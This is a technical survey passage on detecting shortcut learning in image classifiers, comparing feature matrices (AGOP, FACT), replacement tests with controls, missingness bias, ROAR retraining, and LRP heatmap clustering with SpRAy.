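Adding an idle third unit, with weights (1, 1) and no influence on the output, changes the NFM to [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The ansatz then holds exactly, although the network still computes the same function. Whether the ansatz holds evidently depends on how a network stores a function as well as on the function itself.

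Nyström proposes a looser condition, under which the two matrices share their eigenvectors but their eigenvalues can be unrelated. The counterexample satisfies it because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. The canceling network also satisfies it, but its maps are (2, 2) and (4, 0), so the condition is too weak to justify reading the weights as a map. Nyström also derives a measure of misalignment inside the network and splits it into four sources. In the deeper networks tested, the total was often much smaller than the sources because two large ones nearly cancelled, and Nyström concludes that training does not always produce the alignment the condition requires.

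The training method also matters. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained ReLU networks on targets that depend on only a few input directions, using an idealised form of Muon whose step length doesn't shrink with the gradient. After long training, 83–90% of the AGOP's total (the sum of its eigenvalues) lay in the relevant directions, but only 29–50% of the squared weights did. A picture of those weights would contain a lot of clutter that hardly affects the output. Kumar didn't test whether some power of the AGOP would fit better, and the idealised Muon leaves out the approximations and momentum used in practice.

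### A relation that holds when training has converged

Instead of patching the ansatz, Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, ask what must be true of the weights once training has finished. The earlier version of their paper, *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on image i, and let uᵢ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the first layer's sums Wxᵢ. With weight decay, training stops changing W when

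λW + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢxᵢᵀ = 0

Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀuᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ₓℓᵢ xᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is the FACT matrix. The formula holds for a one-weight model f = wx fit to a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, using the loss ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1. The best weight is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, so the NFM is 0.826. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (w − 1)w = −0.0826, and dividing it by −λ = −0.1 also gives 0.826.

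FACT differs from the AGOP in two ways that matter for shortcuts. It uses the gradient of the loss, so it depends on the labels. It also multiplies that gradient by the input, so a pixel that is always black has an entry of zero. Training to convergence with weight decay would therefore remove the weight of 10 that the first classifier in this section puts on a pixel that is always 0.

On ordinary data the two matrices tend to pick out similar features. A recursive feature machine averaged 85.22% accuracy over 120 tabular data sets with FACT and 85.10% with the AGOP, while a kernel machine that learns no features averaged 83.71%. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FACT generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did.

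They then built a case to drive the two apart. The target has four inputs:

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Nearly every example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With a probability of 1 in 100,000, an example instead has each input drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has one hidden layer of 10 units, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and it was trained for a million steps with a weight decay of 0.00001. After training, the cosine similarity with the NFM was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP. The researchers also prove that, for any chosen power of the AGOP, suitable settings bring its similarity with the NFM arbitrarily close to zero.

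The reason is easy to work out for a network that computes the target exactly with the smallest possible weights. At the common point, the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP's diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂ are 0.0004. The entries for x₃ and x₄ come only from the rare examples and are about 0.000017, 24 times smaller. But the weights must produce the large x₃x₄ term however rarely it is needed. By a lemma in the same paper, the NFM's diagonal entries are about 0.046 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.63 for x₃ and x₄, the reverse of the AGOP's order.

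I would be wrong to call either matrix mistaken here.

The AGOP and the weights are both correct, but the AGOP describes how the network responds to typical data, while the weights describe what it can compute on rare data. An auditor looking for a rarely used shortcut might prefer the weights here.

FACT adds little to an audit. Computing it takes the training images, their labels and the decay rate. When the theorem applies, the result equals the NFM, which an auditor can compute from the weights alone. FACT also requires some weight decay, and it correlates poorly with the weights during most of training.

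### Reading a map without the ansatz

A map of the AGOP doesn't depend on this theory. By definition, it shows the average squared response to a small change, for any differentiable network, however it was trained. The ansatz is necessary only for reading the weights as a picture of what changes the output. The measured correlations of 0.970 or more justify that reading for the first layers of the CelebA networks, but the correlations would have to be measured again for a network with a different design or training method.

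Comparing the two diagonals takes little work when the auditor has both the weights and some images, and a mismatch is worth following up with a replacement test. Suppose a region is bright in the NFM and dark in the AGOP. If replacing it changes the output, the response has probably levelled off. If the output changes only when the region's content is pasted into other images, the cue is probably rare. If neither test changes the output, the later layers may cancel or discard what the first layer passes on. If a region is bright in both maps but replacing it has no effect, the auditor can check whether it varies between images, whether replacing it changes the score without changing the predicted class, and whether accuracy falls when it is replaced together with the other bright regions.

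## Skin markings and swapped backgrounds: how the replacement is made

Changing the scene before taking the photograph is the least artificial way to replace part of a picture. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier this way. The classifier, a convolutional network approved in Europe as a medical device, was trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without marks in violet surgical ink. They also cropped the marked pictures closely around the growth to remove the ink.

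Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it clears.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The rise in sensitivity comes from a single extra melanoma, so it means little.

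Using the same mole in both pictures matters because doctors presumably mark the lesions that worry them. In a hospital's archive, the marked moles would tend to look more like melanomas than the unmarked ones, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the ink with the effect of the mole. The ink is also real ink on real skin, so the marked photograph has no pasted edges and looks like one the classifier could be given in a clinic. The researchers added ink to every lesion, which reveals more than removing it from the few that already have it.

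Apart from the ink, two photographs of the same mole can still differ in lighting or angle. Photographing some moles twice without ink would show how much these differences alone change the classifier's answers. They would be unlikely to produce a net increase of 41 false alarms.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. It fell much less than the specificity. If the ink had raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed, yet many benign moles would have crossed the alarm threshold. A tester should therefore measure errors at the threshold that doctors use.

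The cropping result is harder to interpret. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it rose to 97.2%. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and one of these changes evidently helped. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would separate the effect of the ink from the effect of the crop.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images, which would explain the result. Even if they are wrong about the cause, the test still shows that the classifier responds to the ink.

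### Backgrounds from the same class and from other classes

Most features are harder to add or remove than ink on skin. Testers can't photograph the same wild bird at the same moment in front of two different landscapes, so they edit the picture, which also damages it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a way to subtract the effect of that damage in *Noise or Signal*.

They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. A segmentation program cut out the object in each image. To make the new backgrounds, they removed the rectangle around the object in other images and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of background outside the rectangle. They then pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one from a random image of the same class and one from an image of a random class.

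The same-class and random-background versions both have rough edges around the object and small traces of the old background, but only the same-class version has a background that predicts the label. Suppose cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by c points and losing the information in the background lowers it by another b points. Accuracy then falls by c with same-class backgrounds and by c + b with random ones, so the gap between the two conditions is b.

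The results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, show why the subtraction is necessary. The last two columns are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Training images | Unedited | Same class | Random class | Total drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| All ImageNet images of the nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
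| A smaller set of the nine classes | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 20.2 |
| The smaller set with random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

The networks in the top two rows lose almost the same amount when they get random backgrounds. But the network trained on all of ImageNet loses most of its 20 points even when the new background comes from the right class, and its gap is less than half as large as the other network's. Comparing only the total drops would miss this difference in how much the networks depend on backgrounds.

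The bottom row is a good check on the method because backgrounds carried no information during that network's training. As expected, the gap is practically zero. Across other designs, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for those trained only on the nine classes.

The gap is still an approximation. About one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance, so the gap slightly understates the accuracy lost to a wrong background. A gap of 14.3 points implies a loss of about 16.1 points (14.3 × 9/8). The gap may also overstate the loss for an intact object, because a network may rely more on the background when the object has a ragged outline. A same-class background also removes any match between a particular object and its own surroundings, such as a freshly caught tench and the person holding it, so c may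 include some real information.

Xiao and colleagues don't apply the control to every number. They report that the network in the third row needs the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. That figure counts every image the network gets right unedited and wrong with a random background, so it includes errors caused by the cutting. Same-class backgrounds alone lowered that network's accuracy by about 12 points. The gap of 20.2 points is a better estimate of what the background contributes.

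Their experiments also show that the result can depend heavily on the donor image. One insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. For 87.5% of all objects, the researchers found at least one background that changed the answer to the background's class. That figure describes the worst case among many donors, and a random donor would change the answer much less often. The lipstick test pasted one man's eyes into every face, so the effect of that single donor could have been anywhere from weak to unusually strong.

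### When the patch changes the answer

If there is no suitable donor, the tester can black out the region. However, the black rectangle is itself a visual feature that can affect the classifier's output. This effect, called missingness bias, is caused by the artificial look of the removed region rather than the loss of its content.

In one example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of a flatworm photograph, choosing the squares that mattered most to the network, those that mattered least, or random ones. In every case a ResNet-50 stopped recognising the flatworm, and its new answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A pattern of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was reacting to the black squares themselves.

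The same thing happened across 10,000 ImageNet photographs. By the time a quarter of each image was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions had largely lost any connection with the contents. With half blacked out, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important squares first.

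Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, can avoid this problem. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a tester has to fill any region they remove. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers can process any number of tokens, so the tester can simply leave out the tokens for a region. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original answer. When the answer did change, it was usually to a similar one, for example from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

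The bias also makes the heatmaps used to look for shortcuts less reliable. One heatmap method, LIME, blanks many combinations of regions and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues computed LIME heatmaps for the ResNet with eight different blanking colours and found that the top regions agreed little more than random choices would. Removing the regions ranked highest by the ResNet's own heatmap changed its answers about as often as removing random regions. For the transformer with dropped tokens, removing the top regions from its own heatmap changed its answers clearly more often than removing random ones.

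A tester can get some warning of missingness bias from the wrong answers of a thousand-class network. If blanking the corner of a horse photograph changes the prediction from "horse" to "crossword puzzle", the blank itself probably caused the error, whereas a change to "zebra" would be more consistent with a loss of content. This check is not possible with a two-class classifier, because every wrong answer is the other class.

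Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, built a search for shortcuts on dropped tokens. Their transformer divides an image into 196 patches. They drop one token at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls:

Δₖ = (confidence with all tokens) − (confidence without token k)

They then divide the average drop for tokens outside the box around the object by the average drop for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more per patch than the object does. Like any test that removes one region at a time, this one can miss redundant cues, such as a watermark spread over several patches.

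Kang and colleagues argue that dropping a token leaves an input that the network can handle naturally. This is plausible for one token in 196, but less so for half the image if the network was trained only on complete images. Later measurements on medical images suggest that dropping patches doesn't always solve the problem.

### Correcting the output instead

Those measurements come from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their first example is a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they set irrelevant parts of the scan to black, its prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible.

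To measure the bias, they compare how often the network chooses each class on intact and on masked images. If pᵢ is the share of intact images that it assigns to class i, and qᵢ is the share of masked ones, then

bias = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

This is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. It is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If a network divides intact scans equally between "tumour" and "healthy", but calls 90% of masked scans healthy, the bias is

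0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The measure can miss errors because those in opposite directions cancel. A network that gave the wrong answer for half of each class after masking would have the same shares as before and a bias of zero.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the network as it is and adjusts only its final scores. If z is the list of scores for the m classes, MCal replaces it with

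Wz + b

where W is a table of m × m numbers and b is a list of m numbers. It learns both from pairs of intact and masked images, by bringing the corrected scores on the masked image as close as possible to the network's own answer on the intact one. With two classes there are only six numbers to learn. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optimum in which the algorithm could get stuck, and in the researchers' trials it took at most five seconds. Because the bias grows with the masked area, they recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking.

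On one of their three collections of medical images, they obtained these values:

| Method | Bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.170 |
| Patches in the average colour | 0.097 |
| Transformer changed to ignore masked patches | 0.150 |
| MCal | 0.0088 |

With two equally common classes, a bias of 0.170 would correspond to a 50–50 split turning into about 78–22, and 0.0088 to about 57–43. Making the transformer ignore the masked patches, as Jain and colleagues had done, barely helped here. Retraining the network on masked images gave biases between 0.0007 and 0.027 on the three collections, and did better than MCal on the brain scans. MCal also lost much of its advantage when it used a single correction for all amounts of masking, and then it usually did worse than retraining.

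Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. This is fair where a linear adjustment of the scores corrects the bias, because such an adjustment can't restore information that the network has lost. In those cases, the network must still have been detecting the tumour, with its scores shifted towards "healthy".

In a search for shortcuts, though, the correction could hide the shortcut, because it is fitted to make the classifier give the same answers for masked images as for intact ones. Suppose that any black patch lowers the score for "tumour" by 2, and that losing a hospital tag lowers it by another 3. If the tester fits the correction on patches in random places, few of which cover the tag, it adds back about 2 and the tag's effect remains visible. If every patch covers the tag, the correction adds back 5 and hides the tag's effect. The tester should therefore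 fit the correction on random regions before applying it to the suspicious one.

MCal also needs the classifier's scores, but some commercial services return only the chosen label. With a thousand classes, W has a million entries and can easily overfit, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only its diagonal.

### What to put in the gap

Any filling can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the content it replaced, or can fail to remove that content. There is a control for each of these errors.

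| Filling | Error it invites | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | The classifier reacts to the patch, and the result depends on the colour | Put the same patch in random places; try several colours |
| Blur | Enough of the content survives to predict the label | Increase the blur; train a new classifier on the blurred regions alone and see if it beats chance |
| Noise | Weak noise leaves the content readable, and strong noise is an unusual texture | Add the same noise to an irrelevant region of the same size; vary its strength |
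| Generated content | The generator puts back the cue or adds another one | Repeat the test with a different generator; inspect a sample by eye |
| Donor patch | The seams do damage, and the donor brings evidence of its own | Use many donors, some with the same label and some with a different one |
| Nothing (dropped tokens) | The network may never have seen an incomplete image | Drop the same number of tokens elsewhere |

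Blurring is attractive because it leaves no hard edges. When Xiao and colleagues blurred the backgrounds, networks did better than with black backgrounds but worse than with sharp backgrounds from the same class. A blurred meadow is still green, so a small drop after blurring doesn't show that a classifier ignores the meadow. Noise has a similar weakness, which matters for a large ImageNet study that adds noise to whole regions.

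Generated content, or inpainting, looks the most natural, but the generator learned from photographs too. It may fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, which would defeat the purpose of a test meant to remove the insect. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting for this reason. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses a generator to erase objects from scenes, then compares how people and vision-language models describe what is left. To check that the results didn't come from the generator's biases, the study repeats the test with a generator of a quite different design, and the gap between people and models remains. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two generators can share a bias, especially if they learned from similar photographs.

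The simplest control for any filling is to fill a random region of the same size. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* uses this control in an audit that scores how much each part of an image contributes to the task and to a shortcut. The audit masks 12.5% of the image at a time. Masking the regions that matter for the task lowered accuracy more than masking random ones in all but one combination of model and data set. Masking the shortcut regions had a weaker effect, and accuracy often stayed the same or rose. The study calls these tests inconclusive because masking also makes the images unlike the training data. That seems slightly too cautious for the comparison with random regions, because both sets of images have equally large holes.

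As with the eye mask in the lipstick test, the random region should have the same shape as well as the same size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a collection of 200 bird species and trained new networks on what was left. The networks were right 71.0% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% of the time when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps remove little information, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

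Where the images allow it, the best way to fill the suspicious region is probably with a donor patch, using the two conditions that Xiao and colleagues used. The control then replaces the same region and leaves the same kind of seam. Other fillings need a control region elsewhere in the picture, which differs from the suspicious region in content and position.

### Retraining after removal

A more drastic remedy for unusual-looking patches is to train a new network on images that contain them, so that they are no longer unusual. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, as part of a test for comparing heatmap methods called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each method, they replace the pixels it ranks highest with the average colour in both the training and test images. They then train a new network from scratch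 and measure its accuracy. The better the heatmap, the lower the new network's accuracy should be.

Their argument for retraining rests on one striking comparison. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, intact images | 76.68% |
| Original network, 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| New network trained on such images | 63.53% |

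The original network lost 76 points, but the remaining pixels contained enough information to recover 63 of them, so most of the loss came from the images being unlike its training data. By this standard, several popular heatmap methods were no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. One of them squares the gradients before averaging, much as the AGOP does across a data set.

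Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that ROAR tests a different network from the original. They reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels carry the same information. Removing progressively more of the image should eventually reveal this redundancy.

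This defence works reasonably well for ranking heatmap methods but badly for finding shortcuts. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of digits and vehicles, and the networks relied on the digits although the vehicles alone would have been enough for high accuracy. If a tester blanked all the digits and retrained, the new network would learn the vehicles instead, so accuracy would hardly fall and the digits would seem not to matter. This result would help in planning a repair, since it shows that the core feature is learnable, but it gives no information about the network already in use.

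A small example shows that the two tests can disagree even about an input that doesn't predict the label at all. Let z and η be independent random numbers from the same bell curve. The label is the sign of z, and the classifier receives three inputs:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = 2z + η, x₃ = η

Suppose the classifier computes x₁ − x₃, which is exactly z, so it is always right. The input x₃ is pure noise, but the classifier needs it to cancel the noise in x₁. If a tester sets x₃ to its average of 0, the score becomes z + η and accuracy falls to 75%. After retraining without x₃, a new classifier can compute x₂ − x₁, which is also z, and accuracy returns to 100%. ROAR correctly shows that the label can be found without x₃, while the test without retraining correctly shows that the original classifier relies on it.

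Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has the same structure. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and added noise shared among the inputs. When they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, a linear model lost accuracy quickly if it wasn't retrained, but lost none if it was. They count the quick loss as an error in the older test, which skips retraining. But the model had probably been using those inputs to cancel the shared noise, in which case it did depend on them.

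Song and colleagues found a further problem with ROAR, even when it is used only to rank heatmaps. Blurring the heatmaps before running ROAR improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's distortions. Blurred heatmaps select compact blobs, and removing blobs destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels.

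They also constructed a case with two pixels, where the label equals the first pixel and the second is random. A heatmap that always ranks the first pixel higher, regardless of the network, gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel leaves nothing to learn from. A heatmap that correctly showed a bad network relying on the second pixel would get a poor score.

Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut, since the network may learn to predict the label from the shape of the holes. Xiao and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a network they trained on objects against black backgrounds. It was right about 23% of the time on pictures with the object removed, compared with 11% for guessing, probably because the size of the missing rectangle reveals something about the object.

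Developers who have not yet released their classifier can compromise by training it on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with a random half of the patches blacked out in its training images. Black patches then changed its predictions much less often, and its own LIME heatmap outperformed a random one. The masking may change which features the network learns, but if the developer releases this same network, any shortcut the test finds is also in the released classifier.

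## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: comparing heatmaps across a dataset

Diagonal maps don't suit ordinary photographs, because they aren't aligned and the shortcut may appear in only some of them. An auditor can instead make a heatmap for each photograph and look for patterns among the heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 labels such as "horse" and "aeroplane". One of their classifiers recognised many of the horses by a copyright tag. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

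About a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, along the bottom or in the bottom left corner. The tagged photographs all come from one horse-themed picture archive. The classifier that used the tag is a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It measures the edges in many small patches, summarises how the patches differ from 256 typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It makes one summary for the whole picture and seven more for strips and quarters of it, so the linear classifier can give a pattern in the lower left its own weights.

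For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, on PASCAL VOC. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on horses and the network 81.60%, although their averages over all 20 classes were 59.99% and 72.12%. The small gap on horses would have been only a weak hint of a problem, because the Fisher vector classifier also kept up with the network on chairs and sofas.

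### How the relevance gets back to the pixels

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score among the pixels. The output starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the output of i multiplied by the weight between them. For example, suppose two pixels have values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden units have values h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and h₂ = 2x₂ = 4, and the score is h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 5. The relevance of h₁ is then 3 and that of h₂ is 2. The relevance of h₁ is split into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, while all of the relevance of h₂ goes to x₂. The pixels therefore have relevances of 1 and 4, which add up to the score.

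A gradient measures how a small change in a pixel would affect the score, whereas LRP divides the score among the pixels. In the earlier two-pixel example, LRP assigns 0.2 to the first pixel and 0.45 to the second, which is how much the score would drop if each were blacked out. In a nonlinear network, the LRP values and the drops may differ.

The basic rule also gives no relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, even if the classifier depends on that pixel being black. Researchers therefore use different rules for different layers. For the Fisher vector classifier, they spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarse. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) also added a constant to the denominators in *Analyzing Classifiers*, because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, leaving a denominator close to zero. With this constant, the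 relevances no longer add up exactly to the score. As a check, they scrambled image regions in order of relevance, and the score fell faster than when they scrambled them in random order.

### Removing the tag and pasting it in

Bach and colleagues were the first to report the tag, which other researchers had missed during years of using PASCAL VOC as a benchmark. On a tagged photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the lower left corner.

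Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier then failed to recognise the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly did not label it "horse", but did so once they added the tag.

The two edits together are better evidence than either alone. Removing the tag could make the classifier miss the horse because the edit damaged the picture, but damage doesn't explain why the classifier labels a car as a horse when the tag is added. But the edits cover only a handful of pictures, and the meadow may already have brought the car picture's score close to the threshold. Pasting the tag onto every test photograph without a horse would show how often the tag alone is enough to produce the horse label.

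Results across the whole test set also suggest that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Its recall, the share of horse photographs it correctly identified, was considerably higher on tagged photographs than on untagged ones, while the network's was about the same on both. Tagged photographs share a source, so they might have been easier to classify for some other reason, but then the network's recall should have been higher on them too.

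About a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, so removing it everywhere could lower recall by at most about 20 points. A modest drop could therefore still mean that the classifier relies completely on the tag wherever it appears.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Bach and colleagues found the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to do most of the sorting automatically:

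1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5 by 5 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, about log n of them for n photographs.
4. Use the links to find out how many separate groups there are.
5. Look at the heatmaps in each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. An entry of W is 1 if two heatmaps are linked and 0 if they aren't, and the diagonal of D lists each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes them to about 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The heatmaps now form one group, but the jump from about 0.095 to 2 shows that they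 nearly form two. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump in the eigenvalues of a rescaled L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group. Sorting the photographs themselves didn't reveal the tag, because photographs group by colour and composition, and the tag covers only a few pixels.

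SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In a photograph of an aeroplane in the sky, this adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom. In one small group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was on these strips.

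To test this, the researchers replaced the padding in all the aeroplane photographs. Every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, while sky-blue padding lowered it considerably less than padding in random colours. On photographs without aeroplanes, padding in a suitable plain colour raised the score. Padding at the top and bottom had more effect than padding at the sides, which makes sense because photographs of the sky leave out the ground. This test is more thorough than the one for the tag, since it covers thousands of photographs and checks whether padding can raise the score as well as whether replacing it lowers the score. The network's dependence on the padding was fairly weak, though, and it mostly used the aeroplanes themselves.

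### What an average hides, and what looking costs

Bach and colleagues averaged the horse heatmaps, and the corner with the copyright tag was bright in the result, because the tag is always in roughly the same place and the classifier responds to it strongly. But an average can't show how relevance is distributed across the photographs. A corner averages 1 if its relevance is 5 in a fifth of the photographs and 0 in the rest, or if its relevance is 1 in every photograph. In the first case, the classifier might rely on the tag alone for some photographs, while in the second it has a mild bias in all of them. Grouping the heatmaps distinguishes these cases and can also reveal a cue too rare to be visible in an average.

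SpRAy also reduces the number of heatmaps an auditor has to inspect. If a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, an auditor who opens heatmaps at random needs 14 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% had it, she would need 299, or about 6,000 to cover 20 classes. With SpRAy, she inspects a few groups per class. Lapuschkin and colleagues also ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue to decide which to inspect first. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first and boats second, and the classifier turned out to rely on the water to recognize boats.

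SpRAy sorts heatmaps automatically, but a person still has to recognise that a bright corner contains a tag and that the tag is irrelevant. The researchers' claim that it summarises a classifier's strategies without any human interaction is therefore true only of the sorting. People may also miss a shortcut that is visible in the heatmaps. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding, and user studies have since measured how often people make this kind of mistake.

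Even the sorting works poorly for very small groups. For a class of 300 photographs, the natural logarithm of n is about 6, so each heatmap gets about six neighbours. If only three photographs contain a cue, each of their heatmaps has at most two neighbours with the same cue. Its other neighbours are ordinary heatmaps, so the three can't form a separate group.

### Using SpRAy to label groups

Many methods for repairing a classifier require group labels, which give each image's class and whether the shortcut is present, as in Sagawa and colleagues' four groups of hair colour and gender. Real data rarely come with these labels, so Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy as a source of them, using very small groups. They ran each repair method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

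The task was deliberately hard, with little data and a shortcut that almost always matched the label in both the training and validation images. The data include Squares, which is a synthetic collection, and CelebA portraits labelled for smiling, with an added watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. Other shortcuts were gender and colour casts. Each collection came in two versions, one with the shortcut distributed symmetrically across the classes and one asymmetrically.

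SpRAy can work well in an easy case. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits in which half the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear groups, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape. But in their main study, SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance, which made many of the repair methods hard to use in practice. They know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

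Complex features are difficult because they can overlap. Unlike a watermark in a corner, a colour cast covers the same pixels as the object, so two strategies can produce similar heatmaps. Delzer and Bender suggest running SpRAy on the relevance in a deeper layer, where different concepts are more likely to have separate units. But people can't read those maps as pictures, so they have to look at the photographs in each group to work out what they have in common.

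When few images contradict the shortcut, even a low rate of labelling errors is serious. Suppose each of two classes has 500 training images, of which 495 fit the shortcut and 5 contradict it. If SpRAy labels both kinds of image with 99% accuracy, it will probably find all 5 exceptions in each class but also mark about 5 of the other images as exceptions, so about half of the apparent exceptions will be wrong.

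Deep feature reweighting (DFR), one of the repair methods, retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from every group. In this example it would have about 10 images per group, and half of those in the rare groups would have the wrong label. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), another family of methods, uses the labels to find a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut, then suppresses it. With poor labels, the direction may be partly wrong, and suppressing it can remove useful information.

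The most consistently effective method in the comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need group labels. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a person judges whether the true class has changed too. If a bolder watermark changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the person confirms that the face still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This can help even if the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

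CFKD therefore replaces one kind of human work with another. An experiment can use an unbiased model instead of a person, but a developer who had such a model would hardly need to repair the biased one. Choosing settings for any of the methods was also unreliable because the validation set contained so few exceptions.

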